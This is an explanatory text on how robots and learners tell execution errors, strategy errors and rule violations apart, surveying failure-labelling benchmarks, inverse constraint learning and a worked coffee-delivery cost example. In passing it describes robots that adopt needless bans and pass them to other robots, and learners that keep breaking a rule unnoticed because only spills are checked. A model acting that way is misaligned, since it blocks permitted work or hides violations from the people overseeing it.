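A false belief can also look like a constraint, as with the driver who had never heard of the short cut. Someone who takes the long way round the office may think the direct corridor is blocked, or may know that visitors must not use it. Observing one trip after she has seen a colleague walk through the corridor would help tell these explanations apart. If she still goes round, she is probably following a rule.

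## Labels and tests that name the cause

A robot that sees someone take the long way round an office could also ask her or whoever runs the building why. A single answer can identify the cause even when watching a hundred trips doesn't, as long as the question distinguishes between the possible causes.

### Two questions instead of one

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training a chatbot. But "better" can mean more useful or safer. Given a dangerous request, one annotator may choose the thorough answer and another the refusal. Their votes cancel out, even if they agree that the thorough answer is both more useful and more dangerous.

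In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model and the harm judgements train a cost model. The cost model also needs the safe-or-unsafe marks, because a comparison only ranks two answers and doesn't show whether either is unsafe. With the marks, it learns to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Training then maximizes average reward under a soft constraint on the cost, so a single answer can still be harmful.

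A robot that carries coffee could likewise get one label for the delivery and another for the route. If it carries the cup over the laptop without spilling, the delivery is good but the route breaks a rule. If it spills on a permitted route, it has broken no rule, but the cause could still be a wrong strategy or poor execution. If it spills over the laptop, both labels are bad, and the spill still needs its own explanation. RLSF and TraCeS learn from safety labels on whole attempts, which show only whether an attempt broke a rule.

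### Planning failures and execution failures

Robotics researchers have two labels for the poor deliveries, planning error and execution error. In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) asked a language model to explain a robot's failure from a written summary of its sensor data. Later projects took up the paper's distinction between planning and execution. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning error as a wrong division of the task into steps, and an execution error as a step the robot did not complete.

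Zhang and colleagues use similar definitions in WorldFailBench. A planning failure occurs when the robot's choice of targets, subgoals or their order doesn't suit the task. For example, a robot closes a cabinet properly but before putting the soap inside, then pushes the soap against the closed door. An execution failure occurs when the robot fails to carry out an intended subgoal. A gripper might approach the right mug but close beside the handle and miss it.

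The labels roughly match strategy and execution errors, but the two projects would treat a robot that picks up the wrong object differently. The WorldFailBench annotators see the video and the task instruction, and they count a wrong target as a planning failure. Pacaud and colleagues also give their model the written plan. If the task is to pick up the red mug and the robot takes the blue one, the error is in execution if the plan names the red mug and in planning if it names the blue one, even if the videos are identical. Sena and Howard's participants gave the same kind of information about their intended target when they pointed at a plant before reaching for it.

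Many robot policies turn camera images directly into movements without writing down a plan, so an annotator can only describe what the robot visibly did. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their labels establish what caused the behavior inside the policy. In one of their examples, a robot should put soap in a drawer but releases it outside the cabinet without opening the drawer. They label this a "planning failure" because the robot skipped a step. But the policy may have learned the right order of steps and misidentified the closed drawer as open from the image.

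Zhang and colleagues label a failure "Indeterminate" when its type is unclear, for instance because the arm hides the decisive moment. They still count these failures in the total when they calculate how common each type is. If 50 attempts include 10 planning failures, 10 execution failures and 5 unclear ones, each named type has a frequency of 10 in 50. An annotator who had to choose between the two types would have assigned the 5 unclear ones by guessing.

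None of this covers broken rules. The model that judges whether an attempt succeeded is instructed: "Do not assess whether the execution procedure was proper." An attempt that crosses over the laptop without spilling would therefore count as a success, and the annotators who name causes would never see it. Safety needs a separate verdict, in addition to the labels for planning and execution.

### Breaking a success on purpose

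An annotator who watches a failure has to work backwards to its cause. Pacaud and colleagues avoid this by starting from successes and breaking them, so that they know the cause from the outset. They split each successful demonstration into steps and then plant a fault:

- To make a planning failure, they edit the written plan. They name a wrong object or a wrong place, swap two steps, delete one, or insert one that contradicts the rest.
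- To make an execution failure in a simulator, they alter one randomly chosen step. The gripper stays open, closes just beside the object, takes the wrong object, or leaves the right one in the wrong place.

This isn't possible with recordings of real robots, and Pacaud and colleagues judged image-editing software too unreliable about physics to fake a failure. In some cases they instead keep the recording and change the instruction, so a robot that put a spoon in a bowl appears to have been asked to put it beside the bowl. In others they replace the last image with the first, so the robot appears to have done nothing.

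The label on such an example is certain, but in the examples with altered instructions, the robot did a different task without error. These examples are useful for teaching a model to notice when the result doesn't match the request, but they don't teach it what a slip looks like. Pacaud and colleagues compared the planted faults with real ones by running a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelling three failures per task by hand. They found a similar mix of types.

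Their collection holds over 36,000 examples. Guardian, the model they trained on it, makes two yes-or-no checks. Before the robot moves, Guardian judges from the first image whether the plan is right. After each step, it compares images from before and after to judge whether the robot completed the step. The fault is then in the plan or the execution, depending on which check failed. The table shows how often Guardian detected each kind of fault across four test sets.

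| Execution fault | Noticed | Planning fault | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 96% | Contradictory steps | 100% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% | Wrong place or state | 90% |
| Gripper did not close | 86% | Wrong order | 88% |
| Wrong object | 85% | Missing step | 86% |
| Wrong place or state | 61% | Wrong object | 63% |
| All execution faults | 76% | All planning faults | 85% |

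Guardian does worst on executions that look finished, where the robot has moved the right object but left it in the wrong spot. In one case it correctly reported that a pot had moved to the right burner, but missed that the pot was above the burner, not below it. An annotator read the model's written reasoning on 300 examples and found that 68% to 93% of the mistakes, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description of the images.

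Guardian also rejects 9% of steps that went well, which matters because most steps of a competent robot succeed. If 10 steps in 100 fail, Guardian will flag about 8 of those 10 and about 8 of the 90 good ones, so about half of the "execution errors" it reports will be steps on which nothing went wrong.

Guardian's test questions came from two sets of examples from real robot arms that it had not trained on. On the first set, it answered 77% of the execution questions and 89% of the planning questions correctly, against 77% and 85% for GPT-4o, a general model with no special training for this. On the second set, RoboFail, the collection that accompanied *REFLECT*, Guardian scored 86% on execution and 70% on planning, against 80% and 67% for GPT-4o. RoboFail has only 30 planning examples, so the two models' planning scores there differ by one plan. The planning failures in the first set are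 again planted, and nobody has yet shown that Guardian recognises the bad plans that robots come up with by themselves.

### Blaming the error, not its consequences

A planted failure usually has one fault. In a real attempt one error leads to the next, and annotators need a rule for which to blame. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, studied a simulated robot that moves around a kitchen and does household tasks of 2 to 15 steps. A language model chose each step and a learned policy carried it out. The robot failed 81 of 100 attempts. For each failure the reviewers proceeded as follows:

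1. Mark every step whose result differed from what the step should have achieved.
2. Check whether the robot put the error right within its next three tries. If it did, or if it corrected the error later in the attempt, drop it.
3. Among the errors that remain and that stopped the robot from completing the task, blame the earliest.

If the gripper closes on nothing and the robot then carries out the motion of placing the object on a shelf, the grasp caused the failure. If the robot picks the object up on its second try and then drops it beside the shelf, the placement caused the failure. If the robot parks too far from the counter and reaches three times without moving closer, the parking caused all three empty grasps. A learner that attributed this last failure to the last visible error would practise grasping objects that are out of reach.

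By this rule, 17 of the 81 failures began with task planning, 21 with navigation or parking, and 43 with handling objects.

The rule finds an error that the robot did not correct, but the robot may have been able to correct it. The badly parked robot could have driven closer at any time before its steps ran out, so failure became unavoidable only long after it parked. One could equally blame it for reaching again without moving. Blaming the parking makes sense if the aim is to find the earliest useful correction, but this aim is a choice about what to teach.

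The categories also show where in the task the trouble began, but only partly why. If a robot stops a metre from the counter, the label is "navigation" whether the robot picked a bad spot, which is a strategy error, or picked a good one and stopped short of it, which is an execution error.

### How far annotators agree

Wang and colleagues first had a language model propose failure points, three times per attempt, and human reviewers checked the proposals. To test the result, three reviewers independently sorted 30 failures into the three broad categories. All three agreed on 26. Some agreement happens by chance, because over half of the failures involve handling objects and anyone who guessed that category would often be right. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

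$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P$ is how often two reviewers agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if they guessed each category in proportion to how common it is. Here $P$ is about 0.91 and $P_e$ is about 0.38, which gives the reported value of 0.86. A value of 0 would mean agreement no better than guessing, and 1 would mean perfect agreement.

A second test used eleven narrower labels, such as "grasp misalignment" or "unsuitable base orientation". The reviewers did not know which version of the robot they were watching, so they couldn't be swayed by what its designers had tried to fix. They all agreed on 24 of 30 failures, and their majority label matched the original one in 27. With so small a sample, the true match rate could be roughly 74% to 97%. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as a bad placement and a slip during transport. In WorldFailBench, two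 experts agreed on 92% of labels before a third settled the rest.

These are good figures, but they measure whether people apply a rule in the same way. All the reviewers watched the same videos with the same instructions, so a flawed rule would lead them all to the same wrong error. The reruns by Shen and colleagues showed that even the "mistakes" a human annotator marked often leave the chance of success unchanged.

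### From a label to the next demonstration

A cause that nobody has confirmed may still be worth naming if it leads to a better demonstration. Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, built a system that chooses what to ask a teacher for when the teacher will give only 20 more demonstrations. The failures it sorts are the learner's own:

1. The robot practises. In each failed attempt, the system marks the first moment at which the policy's prediction error stays high for several steps.
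2. It describes that moment by the object's position and angle, the distance from the gripper to the object, and how far through the attempt it came.
3. It groups failures with similar descriptions and picks one of the largest groups, preferring severe failures and avoiding groups it has recently dealt with.
4. One model describes images of the failures. Another picks a root cause and a phase of the movement from a fixed list, and proposes where the next demonstration should start.
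5. A program checks that the robot can reach that starting point and that the current policy really does fail from there. If not, the proposal goes back with the reason for the refusal.

This gave the highest average success rate in all ten simulated settings, with one tie. The lead over the best competing method averaged 2.8 percentage points. In three settings where Khanal and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the lead was 9.1 points with 10 demonstrations and 2.8 with 40, so the choice of demonstration matters most when there are few.

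The named causes seem to contribute little to this. When the researchers skipped the grouping and corrected the failure with the highest error, success fell by 4.4 points on average. Removing any other component lowered success by 0.7 to 2.4 points. They ran these tests in only three settings, once each, and call the result a first indication. They did not compare the root causes with human labels. The grouping uses positions and distances, so two failures that look alike on the table will fall into one group even if one came from a misunderstanding and the other from a clumsy movement. The system doesn't record what earlier demonstrations contained, so it can't distinguish a skill it was never shown from one it was shown but failed to learn.

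### Changing the failed action until it breaks a rule

A robot can diagnose a failed action by varying it to see what would have made it fail, rather than by choosing a likely cause from a list. Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer (2021), in *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models*, did this with a robot that grasps drawer handles. The robot has learned preconditions for a grasp, such as that the gripper must be neither above nor below the handle. A failed grasp usually met these preconditions according to the robot's estimate of the handle's position, since otherwise the robot would not have tried it. That estimate may have been slightly off, so the method looks for the precondition that the grasp came closest to violating.

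Suppose a grasp has to be within 1 cm of the handle's centre line, and the robot aimed 0.8 cm above the line and failed. The method shifts the aim at random, typically by 0.4 cm. About three shifts in ten move the aim past the upper limit and almost none move it past the lower one, so the method diagnoses the aim as "too high". If no shift violates a limit, the method widens the range of shifts and tries again. It repeats the search 50 times and keeps the violations that turn up in more than 80% of the searches.

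The robot made 100 grasps at random positions, and 84 failed. The researchers labelled 163 causes by hand, since a grasp can be both too low and too far away. The method identified most of them but also reported about 20 false ones. A wider search produced more false causes, because large random shifts break preconditions unrelated to the failure.

The method's search stops only when it finds a violation, so it always reports a cause, even for a grasp that failed because someone bumped the drawer. It can identify only violations of preconditions on its list. The most common cause by far, with 69 cases, was a gripper too far from the handle, and the method could diagnose it only because the researchers had added that precondition to an earlier version of the list.

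To check the diagnoses, Mitrevski and colleagues moved the failed grasps in the opposite direction and trained the robot on the corrected positions. The robot then succeeded in 37 of 60 grasps with small corrections and 22 of 60 with larger ones. The method diagnoses a failure without rerunning the grasp. It changes the numbers and uses its own model to predict what would have happened, so an error in the learned preconditions carries over into the diagnosis.

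### Which rerun separates which causes

A real rerun, or one in a trustworthy simulator, gives better evidence. Suppose the robot carries the cup along the demonstrator's intended route many times with a perfectly steady hand, while the owner of the desk watches and judges only whether the route is allowed. If a spill over the laptop is what needs explaining, the two verdicts separate all the causes:

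| Steady rerun of the same route | Owner accepts the route | Owner rejects the route |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee usually arrives | Execution error, or bad luck | Constraint violation, and an unsteady hand or bad luck caused the spill |
| Coffee usually spills | Strategy error | Constraint violation and strategy error |

Rerunning a plan without noise can make a wrong plan look right, however. The darts player who hits target A 70% of the time would hit it every time in such a rerun, even though aiming at A was the wrong plan for him. Rerunning a different plan with his usual scatter corrects this, because it shows that he earns more at B. For the coffee, this means simulating the short and the long route with the demonstrator's own tremor. If she would spill far less on the long route, she should have taken it, even if a steadier robot doesn't need to.

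The remaining test repeats the same path without the suspected constraint. If a robot arm jams halfway but completes the movement in a simulation without a certain box, the box explains the failure. A rule doesn't physically block the movement, so when the simulation leaves out the laptop, the cup moves over the desk as before and only the owner's verdict can change. If she now accepts the path, her rule protects the laptop. If she still objects, she may be worried about the papers next to it, and the robot should leave those out of the next simulation.

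Each comparison needs enough runs. Zhang and colleagues looked for small scene changes that make a robot policy fail, changing only one object's position, angle or size. In one case, moving a cup another 4 cm took the success rate from 100% to 0%. They ran each version ten times and kept pairs that differed by at least 30 percentage points. But if a policy's true success rate is 50% in both versions, ten runs of each will differ by that much about a quarter of the time. They therefore kept the list of pairs unchanged and measured all of them again with new runs, which confirmed nearly every difference.

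The choice of simulator matters even more. WorldFailBench tests world models, neural networks that predict what a camera would see after each movement and so can stand in for a simulator. Seven of them replayed 60 such pairs from one conventional simulator, and in 95% of the comparisons they understated how much the success rate changed. In one task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. The models' estimates of how often planning and execution failures occur were also off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while two sets of runs in the conventional simulator differed by 6. Testing the short route in such a model could easily make a bad plan appear to work.

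Even with a perfect simulator, the robot needs to know the route the demonstrator intended, which the recording doesn't contain. The robot can estimate the route by averaging several attempts, or ask her to draw it on the desk before she picks up the cup.

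## What happens when one cause is mistaken for another

A robot that can't ask about the intended route or rerun it still has to carry the next cup, and it will act on whichever cause it infers. Depending on the mistake, a wrong inference may lose it a little time on every trip or send it over the laptop every day.

### Six confusions and their prices

Assigning made-up points to each outcome lets us compare the mistakes. A delivery by the short route is worth 10 points if the coffee arrives and nothing if it spills. The long route always works but takes longer, so it is worth only 6. A trip through a forbidden space is worth −100, even if the coffee arrives.

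The value of the short route depends on what caused the spill. If the demonstrator's hand slipped, the route is sound, practice will bring the robot to 90% success, and a trip is worth 9 on average. If the route is a bad plan, only one open cup in ten arrives without spilling, and a trip is worth 1 on average. A cup with a lid never spills on the short route, so a trip with one is worth 10 unless the space it crosses is off limits.

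A robot that attributes the failure to a slip takes the short route with every cup. One that attributes it to the plan takes the long route with open cups and the short route with lidded ones. One that attributes it to a violated prohibition takes the long route with everything. The table shows the average number of points each one loses per trip compared with a robot that attributes the failure correctly.

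| True cause | Cause the robot believes | Loss with an open cup | Loss with a lidded cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | Strategy error | 3 | 0 |
| Execution error | Constraint violation | 3 | 4 |
| Strategy error | Execution error | 5 | 0 |
| Strategy error | Constraint violation | 0 | 4 |
| Constraint violation | Execution error | 106 | 106 |
| Constraint violation | Strategy error | 0 | 106 |

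The loss of 5 is likely to end by itself, because a robot that practises a bad plan keeps spilling, and nine spills in ten after weeks of practice are hard to blame on poor execution. The losses of 3 and 4 can be permanent, because a robot that always takes the long route never finds out that it could have managed the short one. The robot will also apply an unnecessary ban to soup and watering cans, and perhaps pass it on to other robots, which it may fit even worse.

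If a demonstration failed because it passed through a forbidden space, but the robot attributes the failure to a slip, practice will hide the mistake. The robot will spill less as its hand gets steadier, so if it checks only for spills, it will record 90% success while breaking the rule on every trip.

If a robot thinks carrying cups over a laptop is merely a bad plan, when it is actually prohibited, it will behave correctly as long as the cups are open. Once the cups have lids, the robot sees no reason for the detour and goes straight over the laptop. Its long record of good deliveries couldn't have revealed the mistake, because both beliefs lead to the same behaviour when the cups are open.

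### How sure the robot has to be

Suppose the robot has ruled out a bad plan and gives a prohibition the probability $q$. The short route is then worth

$$9(1-q)-100q=9-109q$$

The short route is worth more than the 6 points of the long route only if $q$ is below $3/109$, or about 2.8%. In the earlier calculation, the robot put the probability of a prohibition at 22% after one spill, which makes the short route worth about −19 points. After a spill and then a success that the desk's owner accepted, the robot had ruled out the prohibition, and the short route was worth about 8 points.

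The rule is still a constraint, despite the penalty of 100. The penalty affects the robot's choices only while the robot is unsure whether the rule exists. Once it knows the rule, it can't cross, even by accepting the penalty.

With these payoffs the robot should be cautious by default, but other payoffs change the threshold a lot. If the owner of the desk only grumbles, so that a forbidden trip is worth −5, the robot should retry unless the chance of a prohibition is above 21%. If a forbidden trip is worth −1,000, the threshold falls to 0.3%. If a forbidden trip keeps its original payoff but there is no long route, so the alternative is no coffee, the threshold rises from 2.8% to 8.3%.

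The number of trips ahead matters too, provided that someone objects the first time the robot breaks the rule. One forbidden crossing then costs 106 points once, while a permitted route gains 3 points on each of $N$ trips. Trying it pays if

$$q<\frac{3N}{3N+106}$$

With 100 trips ahead, the threshold is 74%. This applies only if the harm is limited to 106 points, which may be true of a wet keyboard but not of a scalded child. If nobody objects, the robot keeps crossing, the loss grows as fast as the gain, and the threshold stays at 2.8%.

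Asking whether something is prohibited is usually better than trying it. If the chance of a prohibition is 10%, a robot that has to guess takes the long route and earns 6 points. A robot that can ask earns 9 points 90% of the time and 6 otherwise, for an average of 8.7. The answer therefore adds an average of 2.7 points per trip, or 270 over 100 trips.

A robot that bans every place where a cup has ever spilled would also accumulate bans. On a real desk, the long route would occasionally fail too, so the robot would eventually ban it.

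### Accidents read as permission

Inverse constraint learning can make the serious mistake even when it is given no failed demonstrations. It normally assumes that demonstrators respect the constraint, so it treats an accidental crossing as evidence that crossing is allowed.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such accidents matter. One of their simulated robots, a two-legged runner, earns reward for the distance it covers and can run backwards more easily than forwards. A hidden constraint forbids it to go back past a certain point. They trained an expert that knew the constraint and recorded its runs, then contaminated the data by making the expert take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded runs contained a violation. These violations are execution errors, because the expert was trained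 to stay within the limit.

Four methods then learned from the recordings:

- Binary Classifier Constraint Learning (BC2L) trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and uses the result as a constraint.
- Generative Adversarial Constraint Learning (GACL) also scores each step by how much it looks like the expert's, but adds the logarithm of the score to the reward.
- Maximum Entropy Constraint Learning (MECL) looks for the constraint that makes the expert's runs most probable, given the rewards the expert gave up.
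- Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), their own method, learns a distribution over constraints instead of a single one.

As the share of contaminated runs grew, the learners broke the constraint more often and earned less permitted reward. GACL and BC2L deteriorated most. MECL deteriorated least, though it too got much worse when 80% of the runs were contaminated, and it was not safe even with clean data. With clean recordings of the same runner, MECL's policy broke the constraint in 40% of test runs and BC2L's in 47%, compared with none for GACL and VICRL.

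A calculation with the two coffee routes suggests why MECL holds up better than a classifier. Suppose a trip by the short route is worth 9 to the demonstrators and a trip by the long route 6, and that they choose in proportion to $e^{\text{value}}$. Without any rule, they would take the short route on 95% of trips. Let $\phi$, between 0 and 1, say how far the short route is permitted, so that

$$P(\text{short})=\frac{e^{9}\phi}{e^{9}\phi+e^{6}}$$

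The maximum entropy method picks the $\phi$ that matches the share of crossings in the data and penalizes each crossing by $1-\phi$. The classifier compares that share with the 95% share for a learner that has not yet learned any rule.

| Demonstrations that cross | Cost of crossing, classifier (first round) | Cost of crossing, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
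| 50% | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.80 |

If people cross on only half their trips even though crossing has a higher reward, something must be holding them back. The maximum entropy method uses that fact and the classifier mostly doesn't, but this advantage depends on knowing the rewards. If the short route had no higher reward than the long one, we would expect half the demonstrators to take it even without a rule.

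### Constraints that hold on average

One way to handle accidental violations is to stop requiring every demonstration to satisfy the constraint. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer soft constraints, such as an average of at most 3 units of energy per run. They argue that hard constraints are inadequate where chance plays a part, because the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero.

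Like other inverse constraint learning methods, this one alternates between training a policy and revising the constraint. Each revision raises the costs of the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within a fixed limit.

Suppose the limit on average cost is 1 and the demonstrators pass over the laptop by accident on 5% of trips. The method can raise the cost of a crossing to 20, because the demonstrators' average cost is then $0.05\times 20=1$. A policy that always crosses has an average cost of 20, so the method still rules it out despite the demonstrators' accidents.

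But a policy that crosses on 5% of trips is now within the limit. The demonstrators crossed by accident, whereas a learner that maximises reward will cross on purpose, because the short route earns more reward. With the values above, this loses 5.3 points per trip on average if the space is truly forbidden. Gaurav and colleagues' convergence theorem has the same consequence. If its uniqueness assumption holds, the learner ends up generating the same trajectories as the expert, including the accidental ones. The practical algorithm simplifies the revision and loses this guarantee, though they report that it still converges in their experiments.

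A soft constraint suits limits on an average, such as average energy use. If nobody may enter a space, the learner has to recognise that any crossings into it were accidents, which requires a model of the demonstrator.

### Choosing how cautious to be

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the user decides how cautious the learner should be by setting a confidence level. The method then aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

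For each trajectory, the method estimates the share of people who would judge it safe. It represents uncertainty about that share with a beta distribution, whose two parameters roughly count the demonstrations for and against. At 90% confidence, it uses the value that the true share exceeds with 90% probability. If a new trajectory resembles $n$ demonstrations and nothing counts against it, this value is $0.1^{1/(n+1)}$, which is 0.46 for two demonstrations, 0.79 for nine and 0.98 for 99. The constraint therefore loosens as evidence of safety accumulates.

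The experiments use the simulated robots and highway driving tasks from the earlier benchmark. At 70% confidence, the learner's violation rate fell below 30% for four of the five robots; every method struggled on the fifth, a pendulum. For a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, the learner received more reward as the number of demonstrations rose from 100 to 300, so a user can tell whether it is worth collecting more.

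They found that a confidence of 70% to 80% best balanced violations against reward, but in their scoring a violation only stops a run from counting. For the coffee, a violation loses 106 points and an unnecessary detour loses 3, which gives the threshold of 2.8%, or a confidence of roughly 97%.

The method doesn't solve the problem of accidents, because Subramanian and colleagues trained it only on runs without violations. They leave demonstrators who make mistakes to future work. The method would currently count an accidental crossing as one more demonstration in favour of crossing, and a higher confidence level would only partly offset this.

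Learning from reviewers' verdicts doesn't require assuming that demonstrators are faultless, since a reviewer can reject an accident. But wrong verdicts can do similar damage, as flipped labels did in the TraCeS tests on the one-legged robot.

### Small errors in the demonstrator model

A learner can also misjudge the demonstrator even when every recording is clean. Suppose she would deliver 59% of cups by the short route. The route is then worth 5.9 points to her, so she sensibly takes the long one every time. A learner that overestimates her success rate by two percentage points values the short route at 6.1 points. If it also assumes that she always takes the best permitted route, it has to conclude that the short route is forbidden.

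Because the learner misjudged the value of one route by 0.2 points, it inferred a rule that doesn't exist. If it can deliver 90% of cups by the short route, following the rule loses it 3 points per trip. The learner has mistaken poor execution for a constraint, although she never spilled anything. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's bound on clumsiness offers some protection, because it ignores routes that would have been only slightly better.

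Other errors in the model do less damage. Suppose she takes the short route on 27% of trips and chooses with a reliability $\lambda$, as in the model of the darts player. The learner infers that she values the long route more by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

If the learner assumes that $\lambda$ is 1, it infers a gap of 1 point, and if it assumes 0.5, it infers a gap of 2 points. An error in $\lambda$ changes the size of the gap but not its sign, so a learner that only has to choose between these two routes will still choose correctly. The size matters when the learner has to weigh the gap against something else. At a $\lambda$ of 0.01, the same trips would imply a gap of 100 points, as large as the penalty for breaking a prohibition.

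Skalse and Abate (2024) study the general problem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and conclude that very mild errors in the assumed link between a person's preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Grasping or moving

Two studies from 2026 measured how much a machine gains from correctly identifying which part of a failed attempt caused the failure. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, studied a robot arm that chooses a grip and then moves with that grip fixed. If the robot picks up a hook by its tip, it can't pull anything with the hook, however well it moves afterwards. If it learns only that the pull failed, it may retrain the movement and leave the grip unchanged.

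One scheme divides robot failures into three classes: the grip was in the wrong place for the task, the grip slipped, or the grip was fine and the later movement failed. The last class includes both bad plans and clumsy movements, so the scheme doesn't separate strategy errors from execution errors, but it does identify which part of the robot to retrain.

Xu and colleagues produce the training labels by having the robot run the task 100 times with the same grip and only small changes. If at least 80% of the runs succeed, they judge the grip adequate and blame the occasional failure on the movement. If at most 20% succeed and objects slip or drop, they blame the grip. They discard cases in between or give them uncertain labels. In one test, replacing this middle band with a single cut-off at 45%, which forced a label onto nearly every case, lowered the final success rate from 80.7% to 59.3%.

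A network trained on these labels assigns probabilities to the three classes after a single run. A failure blamed on the grip lowers the score of similar grips and counts less in training the movement. A failure blamed on the movement counts fully in that training, and the robot practises more often from grips where the movement is the problem.

The test covered eight simulated tasks and five kinds of learner. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the original policy. PPO and SAC are reinforcement learning methods, a diffusion policy generates movements by gradually removing noise, and π0.5 is a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements.

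| Learner | Improve movement only | Improve grip only | Improve both, without attribution | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −28.1 | −38.7 | −6.0 | +31.5 |
| SAC | −54.6 | −54.5 | −8.1 | +7.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | −9.4 | −9.9 | +23.9 | +54.1 |
| Diffusion policy | +8.9 | −4.7 | +18.2 | +25.7 |
| π0.5 | −25.2 | −45.9 | +5.6 | +19.5 |

Working on only one part made the robot worse in nine of ten cases. The full method helped every learner, but it also adds components the other versions lack, so this table doesn't isolate the effect of attribution. Controls on two of the tasks come closer to doing so. The figures are percentages of runs that succeeded.

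| Version | PPO | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 31.8 | 23.0 |
| Both parts, without attribution | 51.6 | 24.4 |
| Full method with shuffled attributions | 24.0 | 16.1 |
| Full method without the penalty for slippery grips | 24.5 | 10.9 |
| Full method with extra practice on randomly chosen grips | 53.7 | 43.9 |
| Full method | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Attributions from the simulator's own records | 80.4 | 72.0 |

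In the shuffled version, each failure was assigned the cause attributed to a different failure. The number of failures in each class and the amount of extra practice stayed the same, so only the match between failure and cause was lost. That alone pushed the success rate below that of the original policy, which had not been trained on its failures.

Two people labelled 150 failures from videos without seeing the network's answers. The network was right in 138 of them, counting the three that the people could not classify as errors. Both labellers had helped design the method, so this isn't independent confirmation. On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 11.2% to 76.8% over five tasks with 50 trials each. Xu and colleagues say that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attribution, because the original policy also had no separate step for choosing a grip.

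The network has no class for "something else", and they warn that a camera or hardware fault may be classified as one of the three causes and misdirect the training. It also has no class for a broken rule, and success means only that the robot completed the task, so the experiment tests the confusions that lose 3 or 5 points in the coffee example but not those that lose 106.

### Reports that show earlier mistakes

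A failure can also be blamed on the wrong moment. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, let language models write programs that control a simulated robot. After each round, the model reads a report on how its program did and edits the code. In one experiment they varied only whether the report gave one result for the whole run, one for each motion of the arm, or one for each skill, meaning a step such as locating the wrench or grasping it. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded in new scenes.

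| Report | Tool hanging | Syringe packing | Gear meshing | USB-C insertion | Cable routing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, before any report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| One result per run | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| One result per motion | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| One result per skill | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 | 52 |

In tool hanging, the robot has to hang a wrench by its ring. When the model received one result per run, the result showed that the wrench had missed the hook, so the model kept rewriting the final reach. The error came earlier, when the program estimated the ring's position incorrectly, so the robot reached accurately to the wrong place. A report on each skill exposed the error because it includes the program's estimates after each step. A report on each motion can't show it directly, because locating the ring involves no motion.

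More detail didn't always help. Success at syringe packing fell from 90% with one result per run to 50% with reports on each skill. Chen and colleagues explain that a syringe lying across the opening already shows what went wrong, so one result per run is enough. This explains the 90% but not the 40-point drop. Perhaps a longer report gives the model more steps to blame wrongly. In gear meshing, reports on each motion did ten points better than reports on each skill, but that gap could easily be chance.

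Showing the model the right moment accounts for only part of the gain in tool hanging, which also depends on what else the report contained. In a companion experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how the report described positions. Tool hanging reached 25% when the report gave positions in room coordinates, 63% when it gave them relative to the objects, and 90% when it also marked the parts that matter, such as the ring. The results with marked parts match those for the reports on each skill in all five tasks, so those reports evidently marked the parts too.

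Models given the same information differ in how well they find the cause. In a separate comparison, four models started with success rates between 43% and 45%. After two rounds of the same kind of report, Claude Opus 5 reached 74%, Claude Fable 5.1 64%, GPT-6 Astra 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 46%.
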